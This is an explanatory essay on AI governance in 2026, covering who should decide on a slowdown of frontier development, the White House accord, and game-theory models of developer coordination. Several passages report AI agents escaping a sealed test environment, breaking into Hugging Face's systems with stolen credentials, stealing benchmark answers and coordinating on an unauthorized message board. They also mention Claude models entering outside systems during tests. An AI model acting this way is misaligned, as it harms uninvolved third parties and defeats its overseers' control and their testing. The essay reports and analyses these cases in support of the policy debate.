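# Why AI developers want different bodies to decide on a slowdown

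## What a slowdown would be and who could decide on one

In 2026 the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems said AI development should slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most detailed proposal, in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer xAI, backed it the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown.

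All of these companies except Nvidia are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the most capable level. They disagree about how fast to go and who should decide. Zuckerberg would leave the decision to each company. Others want an agreement among developers, a national law or a deal between governments, and most of them want some mixture of these. Who decides will largely determine whether a slowdown happens and which companies it hurts, so developers that agree about the danger can still care a great deal about who makes the decision.

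### Slowing, halting, holding back and banning

A slowdown, which its supporters prefer to call pacing, is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, short of a halt. Altman wrote in a post, quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, that AI progress will stay rapid but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". A slowdown in this sense is hard to verify because nobody can observe how fast a company would otherwise have gone. A developer that needed eight months for its next model anyway could present that time as restraint. A halt is easier to verify, since anyone with access to a data center can tell whether a training run has stopped.

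A halt stops the improvement of AI models altogether, at least for a time. Campaigners asked for one in an open letter in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the idea made little sense then because models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying the risks of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His own proposal would let training continue. Companies would take enough time to align their models (to get them to act as people intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

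When a release is delayed, the developer has already built the model and keeps working on the next one while customers wait. The Trump administration caused several such delays in mid-2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls took two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to split the rollout of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. Such measures can keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, but they do much less to control what happens inside the company. For example, one of the two OpenAI models that broke into another firm's systems that July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

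A ban makes some kind of AI illegal. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, discusses that push alongside the chief executives' statements and suggests that backing a slower pace may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose.

### What a slowdown could consist of

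Berkowitz also doubted, with good reason, that the chief executives meant the same thing by "slow". Amodei's September essay refers to limits on the rate of unchecked progress but does not specify one design, and the possible designs would require different measurements.

The simplest slowdown is a waiting period between model generations. After finishing a model, a developer waits a fixed number of days before training its successor, or before using the new model to help develop that successor. To check compliance, an inspector needs little more than a reliable record of when each training run began. But a waiting period doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last, and a company could use the wait to prepare a larger improvement.

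Under a capability threshold, development continues until a model passes a set level of capability in testing, then stops until safeguards catch up. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the company promises to stop development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk, and to resume only once it has stronger safeguards. Nolan reports that after the July break-in, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed that threshold, and the company did not confirm whether it had. Thresholds also depend on accurate test results, and the OpenAI models broke into the other firm to steal the answers to a test.

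A compute limit caps the computation used in a training run, or the number of chips a developer may use. It is the easiest limit to check from outside the company because chips and electricity are physical. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a cap would restrict capability less each year unless somebody kept lowering it.

The remaining design limits how much AI research AI systems may do. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A rule might require human approval for certain experiments, or bar the newest model from working on the next one.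 Of the four designs, this one addresses the developers' stated fear most directly. It is probably also the hardest to police, because it concerns how a company divides up its own work, which an outsider would need to be on site to see.

### Five questions about a venue

A venue is the body or process that decides whether, when and how development slows. Five questions distinguish one venue from another: who decides, what triggers a decision, whom it binds, who checks compliance, and what happens to violators. Two proposals with identical thresholds and waiting periods can have very different results if one lets the developer apply the rule to itself and the other has a regulator apply it.

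| Venue | Who decides | Trigger | Whom it binds | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | Its executives and board | Its own tests and safety policy | Itself | Its staff, plus any outsiders it admits | Bad press, lost customers, lawsuits |
| Agreement among developers | The members, or a body they fund | A threshold or schedule in the agreement | Members only | Rivals, or the joint body | Exposure or expulsion; the others may speed up again |
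| National law | A legislature and a regulator | A threshold in the statute, or a regulator's order | Every developer within the country's legal reach | Inspectors or approved auditors | Fines, or an order to stop training |
| International agreement or body | Governments jointly | A threshold in a treaty, or a joint decision | Member states and, through them, their developers | International inspectors, or the other states | Sanctions, or the collapse of the deal |

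Bodies lower in the table tend to have wider reach but take longer to act. A company can act within hours. Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and no parliament or treaty body could have responded as fast. But the pause applied only to OpenAI, which alone decided when to end it.

Actual proposals do not always fit in one row of the table. Hassabis has suggested a standards body that the industry would probably pay for, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body would fall between an agreement among developers and a national law. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and training process. They could serve under any of the four venues, but the venue would affect whether the company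 could remove them.

### The dispute from June to November

On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. People could still treat the risk as a forecast then, but on 21 July OpenAI disclosed an incident that gave the argument a concrete example.

OpenAI had been running two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in a sealed internal environment to measure their hacking skills. According to Nolan, the models found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and took the answers to the benchmark that OpenAI was testing them on. Axios reports that the computing company Modal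 Labs was also a victim. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its tests. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

The scale of the incident became clear only on 26 August, when OpenAI published a report alongside an independent review by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems. Early accounts had suggested that it involved one or two agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted roughly 700 that had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. About 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board while working out how to get past the test.

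No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei concedes. He worries about a similar swarm with greater abilities. In September he wrote that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess about future capabilities, and the incident cannot confirm it. The incident does establish that a leading developer lost control of its agents for days and that the victim noticed first. Amodei added that milder incidents had occurred elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

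On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports 1,224 signatures and passes on a tally of 546 from Anthropic (nearly a tenth of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

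Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly. With midterm elections two months away, members of Congress began to demand action. OpenAI published a long statement supporting mandatory national safety requirements, and a few days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay.

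He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: the Hugging Face incident, and the pace of AI progress since the summer, which he put down mainly to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer admits outside assessors who check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
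2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not insist on the order, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others. Applying the five questions to his plan shows that it moves through all four venues, starting with a promise by one company.

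According to Berkowitz, the replies came within hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis replied in the evening that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Late that night David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

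On Tuesday 15 September Zuckerberg declined to support an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so every developer has a reason to align its models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He said Meta had already delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without calling on anyone else to do the same. Huang told a conference that day that a company with an unsafe product should stop and fix it, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

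President Trump's first reaction was about China: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) contrasts this with calls from Barack Obama and Kamala Harris for more public oversight. Trump took a softer line two weeks later, on 29 September, when he and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary internal and external checks, which he praised as "self-policing". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Amodei, who was less enthusiastic at the same event, as saying that the mechanism for addressing the risks "is still under discussion".

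Amodei returned to that mechanism on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines five principles for national legislation and repeats that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had meanwhile delayed training of its own, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports.

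### Several venues at once

Most companies have not picked a single venue for deciding on a slowdown. In its September statement, OpenAI supported national requirements, state laws, cooperation with other developers, and international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Anthropic lists about as many options. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators, but objected to leaving control with "a handful of entities". Even Zuckerberg and Huang, who oppose a coordinated slowdown, signed an accord that leaves open the possibility of its voluntary steps becoming law, although Huang had said two weeks earlier that the industry needed no new laws.

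A company's first choice of venue and the conditions it attaches to the others therefore reveal more about what it wants than a list of its endorsements does. OpenAI said that it would work with other developers with or without government support, whereas Amodei thinks that some useful kinds of coordination cannot go ahead without it. He also thinks democracies should slow down by no more than the lead that American companies hold over Chinese ones, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Musk thinks few government officials understand the technology well enough to review a new model. He would rather give competitors a week or two to look for problems in it.

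Political scientists call this way of choosing among decision-makers venue shopping, which means steering an issue toward the institution most likely to give a favorable answer. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the idea in the early 1990s in their work on American policymaking. In one of their main cases, opponents of nuclear power could get little from the federal bodies that had promoted the industry, so they turned to courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress. The term doesn't imply bad faith, since people who sincerely believe a reactor is dangerous will look for a favorable venue just as people who want to hurt a competitor will.

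Developers' preferences about who should decide are hard to interpret because different motives could explain them. The less flattering possibility, which Sacks had in mind, is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. A more mundane possibility is that developers are worried about antitrust law, which, with some exceptions, forbids competitors to agree to limit competition. A company that would gladly slow down alongside its rivals may still want a government to order the slowdown because its lawyers have told it not to make such an agreement itself.

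## The case for each company deciding for itself

Mark Zuckerberg has made the fullest case for leaving the pace of AI to each company. In Meta's long essay *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August, he set out a general theory of who should hold power over advanced AI and explained why he thinks a shared limit would be dangerous as well as unnecessary. In a short post on 15 September, he applied the theory to the slowdown, discussing customers, lawsuits and Meta's own conduct.

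### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg (2026) first argues that customers will leave a developer whose agents ignore their instructions. He thinks trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that distinguish one agent from another, whereas most proposals for a slowdown assume that alignment lags behind capabilities and needs time to catch up. If he is right, competition already pushes developers toward safety.

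He then argued that developers face large legal claims if their models cause harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. He needs this point because many possible victims never bought the product and cannot punish a developer by switching to another.

Finally, he argued that a company that finds a problem can stop by itself. Meta held back Muse, its personal agent, for several months to work on safety and security, and he described the delay as day-to-day work. He repeated the point to NBC News later that month, saying that each lab should "take the time that you need internally" and that there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

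The post also recommends hiring outside evaluators, which Meta already does in some areas, and committing most of a company's computing power to serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wants outside evaluators and shares the worry about AI building its successors. The two men disagree mainly about whether one developer's restraint should depend on other developers' restraint.

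In the August essay, Zuckerberg makes a deeper objection to coordination. He most fears a single dominant system, or a small group in control of one, and he thinks that restricting access to AI leads to that outcome. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, business and AI itself: many agents with different owners, built by several developers whose models have different values, would keep one another in check. He also warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

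But Zuckerberg does not want chief executives to decide alone. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to check each release against them, and he thinks an industry-wide version would help. He also wants the government involved, as he did in 2019 when he asked governments for new internet rules. He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers can repair weak points in critical systems before the public gets access to the models. However, the directors' new power covers releases, while most of the fears behind the slowdown concern training. Zuckerberg also controls Meta as its founder, so the directors who would restrain him need his consent to keep their seats.

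### Huang and the demand for chips

Jensen Huang reaches the same conclusion with a simpler argument. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he called the choice between speed and safety a false one at the September conference where he urged companies to run as fast as they can. Later that month he argued that the industry would have to invent technology to make AI safer, just as it does to make AI more capable. On this view, a general slowdown could delay safety tools too.

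Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train and run their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. A compute limit would cap purchases directly, while a waiting period between model generations might cost Nvidia little, since developers would still need chips to serve their customers. Amodei argued at the same conference that even if AI progress froze, companies would be using perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. If he is right, demand for chips could grow for years without a better model. But developers also buy chips in expectation of larger training runs, and Nvidia has reason to dislike anything that lowers that expectation. Huang may be right, but his opposition is weak evidence that a slowdown is unnecessary, because he would have a motive to oppose one even if it were needed.

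### "You guys are the frontier"

Opponents of new rules in Washington responded to the companies' alarm by putting the responsibility on the companies. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders 2026) collects their statements from the weekend after Amodei's essay appeared. David Sacks, who had built the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told Amodei to go ahead, because "you guys are the frontier", and to stop pretending that the companies needed anyone's permission. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and warned about China on two Sunday television programs. He said the companies building AI have a corporate responsibility to make it safe. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, said the administration was studying a "kill switch" but would like the private sector to run any slowdown.

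Sacks has a good point about the leading companies. They set the pace of the frontier, so if they all slowed down, it would slow down too, at least until someone else caught up. No American law requires a company to train its next model by a certain date. A chief executive who believes the work is becoming dangerous but continues at full speed should explain why.

But Sacks's "you guys" refers to several companies. One company can slow down without permission, but the others can then carry on, and the frontier barely slows. Slowing the frontier would take several companies acting together, and they may need the government's help to do that lawfully. Sacks's dare is therefore a fair test of whether a company will give something up for its beliefs, but a poor test of whether it honestly wants coordination, because a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still decline to be the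 only one that follows it.

Johnson also made a practical argument. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports his view that advances in the technology had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete, and that consensus was elusive. Trump said that the models are so complex that outsiders find it hard to get into them. Both points support leaving the decision to the people who built the models, who can act before a legislature has finished its hearings, but neither shows that they will. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, also ruled out a moratorium, but he wanted the federal government to play a much bigger role.

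### The White House accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September, the administration put this preference into the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord takes its name from the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Huang.

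The text fills about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
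2. **An internal checking team.** Employees confirm that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors in the other three layers and see that the company deals with the problems.

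The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Asked about misuse of the models, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, which can give a voluntary pledge some legal weight.

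None of the four layers limits the speed of AI development. A company must have ways to fix problems promptly, but it doesn't have to stop training while it fixes them, and the layers set no waiting period or capability threshold. According to the passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

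The accord is much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and Zuckerberg's post two weeks earlier began in nearly the same way. The accord's board committee also resembles the arrangement he had announced for Meta in August. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks took it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

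On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Executives who want to release a model can overrule an internal team that has found a problem. The accord's board committee would give such a team someone else to tell, though this would help only if the directors were willing to overrule management.

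### Harm to people who are not customers

Customers are good at punishing faults they can see. If Muse books the wrong flight or leaks a private message, its owner will notice and may leave. The incidents of summer 2026 did not affect customers this way. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed Hugging Face, but the service ChatGPT subscribers received got no worse. One of the two models involved was an internal prototype with no customers. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems without authorization from test environments, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident. All of these incidents happened during tests, where no buyer could have rejected the product.

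Zuckerberg's August essay defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals, within legal and safety boundaries. Customers will pay for help with their goals, but the boundaries mostly protect other people, and a customer who wants to do harm will see them as a defect. Under this definition, competition for customers rewards obeying them more reliably than protecting everyone else.

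Zuckerberg also writes that if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Meta's social networks give reason to doubt this. They have billions of users, yet in August 2026 the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general, who alleged that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to young people and misled the public about the risks. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but mass adoption clearly did not resolve whether the platforms served their users.

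### Damage larger than a company can pay

A defender of Zuckerberg could reply that the $18 billion settlement shows that liability works. The penalty is serious, but it came long after the platforms had reached a mass audience. This kind of liability can work when harm builds up slowly and leaves both the victims and the defendant able to go to court.

The law on harm by AI agents is still unsettled. Duball describes a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating the state's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. If they win, every developer will have a stronger reason to contain its models. Anthropic, preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply. This uncertainty can make a company more careful or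 encourage it to gamble that it will never have to pay.

Even perfectly clear law would leave what economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so damage beyond that amount gives it no further incentive to be careful. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose a company worth that much runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the owners' expected loss is only 1% of $1.4 trillion, or $14 billion, so a company that cared only about money would spend no more than that. The gap grows with the size of the disaster. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and after an existential catastrophe there would be no court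 to award damages.

Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap by making developers pay for a risk before the harm occurs, but a legislature would have to require it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, therefore calls for strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

### How much the Muse delay proves

The Muse delay supports a modest version of Zuckerberg's claim, namely that a company can hold back a consumer product for months, without an agreement, when the faults would hurt its own customers and reputation. But Meta delayed a release, and Zuckerberg has not said that it also slowed the training of its models. Safety may not have been the only cause. In July Curran (2026) posted that Zuckerberg had told employees that AI agents had not progressed over the previous four months "in the way we expected". This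 is a secondhand account of an internal meeting, but if it is accurate, Muse may have been late partly because it wasn't good enough yet. Anthropic's delay of its own training is closer to what advocates of a slowdown have in mind.

The August essay also gives the best reasons to doubt that companies will slow their training on their own. Zuckerberg calls AI perhaps the most competitive industry in history and says that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He argues that once AI systems are capable of recursive self-improvement, any lab that does not devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind, and the winner might get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to the public.

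That commitment limits the share of chips used for self-improvement, so the number of chips can still grow. If a company reserves 30% of its chips for self-improvement and then doubles its total, it doubles the chips it uses for self-improvement without breaking its promise. More importantly, the size of the share depends on what rivals do, because Zuckerberg wants it to be large enough to compete. Other developers ask for coordination because of this same dependence on rivals. Zuckerberg comes close to acknowledging the problem in the essay, where he says that if self-improving systems show signs of harmful behavior, the labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately". But six weeks later he told NBC that the industry needed no coordination.

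### What a shared limit could hide

Zuckerberg's side still has a serious argument that coordination has its own dangers. Developers that compete on safety have reason to look for flaws in one another's models and publicize them, and customers who hear of a flaw can switch to another developer. If every developer follows the same schedule and standard, a mistake in the standard will appear in every model at once, and no company gains by exposing it. Amodei told the September conference that it is tempting to call a competitor unsafe, and that the more responsible reaction to a rival's accident is to examine one's own record. That is decent advice for a chief executive, but if everyone in the industry followed it, the public would get fewer warnings.

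Hugging Face's experience also offers some support for the reply. Zuckerberg points out that the company relied on widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities. A limit that kept good models away from defenders would have made that work harder. Meta has acted on this belief. Fortune (2026) reports that, on the day of the August essay, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open-source model that can run on a personal computer. But openness also weakens Zuckerberg's argument, because a company can pause a service that it runs on its own machines but cannot recall a model that strangers have already downloaded.

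The strength of the reply depends on what the developers would share. It is a strong objection to a single safety method for everyone, or to a rule that keeps defensive tools from the people who need them. It is a much weaker objection to a waiting period between training runs, because companies could still criticize each other and compete on price, reliability and safety during the wait. Competition also did little to expose the Hugging Face attack. The company under attack discovered it, and none of OpenAI's rivals could see into the sealed environment where it began.

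## The case for an agreement among the leading developers

A developer that would slow down if its rivals did, but doubts they will, can first try to reach an agreement with them. Few companies build models near the frontier, and they know much better than any legislator what those models can do. If the law allowed it, they could agree on a shared limit within weeks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have offered

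Coordination among developers, the second step of Amodei's plan, would give researchers more time to work on safety. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would let them greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He argues that the companies could do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" if they took the extra time together.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had offered to work on standards with other developers, even without government support. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, would start with monitoring, so that developers notice when a model pursues something they did not intend. This would include models that only their own staff use. He wants any such standards to complement federal law, not replace it.

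The part of this offer that needs no government is also the easier part, because a monitoring standard costs money and slows developers somewhat but doesn't cap their progress. Lehane also wants shared rules on when development should slow or stop, but he asks governments to establish them. Altman has gone further. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. It also reports that both remarks now appear in a lawsuit accusing four developers of an illegal agreement.

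Altman accepts that slowing down has drawbacks. Huamani quotes him as saying that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) "have significant costs", but that American competitive pressure is no excuse for recklessness. Axios reports that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, used stronger language, comparing the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writing that survival depends on coordination.

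### The bodies that already exist

The developers could build on the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. Sharing this information is useful, but it doesn't commit any member to train more slowly.

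At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. However, each company set its own thresholds, and the pledge did not provide for inspectors.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that cooperation among the developers may be important for safety because it could prevent a race to the bottom. But the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Their doubt is reasonable, since sharing information is much easier than giving up a lead, and the existing bodies have only had to share information.

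### When a promise is enough

A simple example shows when an agreement could work without government backing. Two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each number is the value of an outcome to the company making the choice, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

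Suppose first that racing while the rival slows is worth 3, and let *p* be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which is when *p* is above two thirds.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Neither company wants to race if it is sure the other will slow down. But a company that thinks there is a 60% chance its rival will slow down will race, because the expected payoff is 2.6 for racing and 2.4 for slowing down. Two companies that both want to slow down can therefore end up racing because they don't trust each other.

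In this case the developers need reliable information about each other rather than fines, so an agreement among themselves could be enough if it came with good inspection. Such an agreement gets harder as the number of companies grows. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing, all four will slow only about 66% of the time. If one rival racing ahead is enough to spoil the result, that is just short of the two thirds required.

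Now suppose racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from keeping the agreement, whatever the rival does. Even a company that is certain its rival will slow gets 5 by racing and 4 by keeping its word. This is the prisoner's dilemma, as Axios called the developers' position in its July headline. Better information doesn't help, because each company would cheat even on a rival it trusted completely.

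A penalty for racing makes slowing the better choice if it is larger than 2 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival slows. The penalty must be above 1 if the rival is certain to slow and above 2 if the rival is certain to race, so only a penalty above 2 makes slowing the better choice at every probability. A smaller penalty can still help. For example, a penalty of 1.5 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt in which each company slows if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

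Competitors cannot easily impose such a penalty on each other. They could write fines into a contract, but a court might refuse to enforce them if the agreement broke antitrust law, and a member that expected to win the race could leave. A government can fine a company that never agreed to anything, so the higher payoff is an argument for a national law.

Which payoff is right depends on what a company believes. A chief executive who thinks a reckless race could end in catastrophe should prefer a shared slowdown to a lead over rivals, which fits the payoff of 3. Zuckerberg's remark that a two-month lead is incredibly valuable fits 5 better. Public statements don't settle which payoff a company has, because a company with the higher one would also gain from persuading its rivals to slow down.

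Repetition could partly replace a fine as a deterrent to cheating. Suppose each company slows for as long as the other does, and races forever after a breach. At the higher payoff, a company that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. Cheating loses if the company values each round at more than a third of the one before. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, that fraction rises to about 58%, so quick detection matters a good deal. The threat is useless if one round of racing decides the contest for good, as some developers fear would happen with recursive self-improvement.

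### The company that stays out

A third company that keeps racing makes the agreement worth less to its members. It can take their customers, and it may build the dangerous system they were trying to avoid. Suppose its presence lowers the value of a joint slowdown from 4 to 3.5 without changing the other values. Even in the easier case, where racing alone is worth 3, each member now has to be more than 80% sure that the other will slow down for slowing to be the better choice. If the value of a joint slowdown falls to 3, slowing is never the better choice.

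Meta is the obvious outsider in the United States, since Zuckerberg has refused to join an industry-wide slowdown, and Chinese developers are the outsiders abroad. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Amodei later proposed slowing by no more than the American lead, in an attempt to limit how much an outsider could undermine the slowdown. A competitor six months behind takes little away from a three-month delay but a lot from a year-long one.

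An agreement among the leaders can therefore work for a limited time even if some companies refuse to join. A longer slowdown would have to bind those companies too, and an industry body has no power over companies that aren't members. It would take a national law to bind Meta and an agreement between governments to bind Chinese developers.

### Conditional promises in the safety policies

The developers' safety policies make their restraint depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Lehane's promise that OpenAI will "slow or stop" when it cannot make a system safe refers to this framework,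 so the promise is not absolute.

Google DeepMind was more open about its dependence on what other developers do. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they protect society only if everyone uses them, and says that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Meta's framework of the same month contained a subtler condition. It reserved the "critical" level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model that added nothing to what rivals had already released would fall below that level.

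Anthropic has moved the furthest. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. In a 2024 version, it added that it might lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, in which case it would press the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the core pledge, as *Competition*, a topic page on the website Frontier Voices, recounts. The replacement still provides for delay, but mainly when Anthropic believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

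Conversely, Anthropic later said it expects that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", in a statement quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A company would behave this way in a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too.

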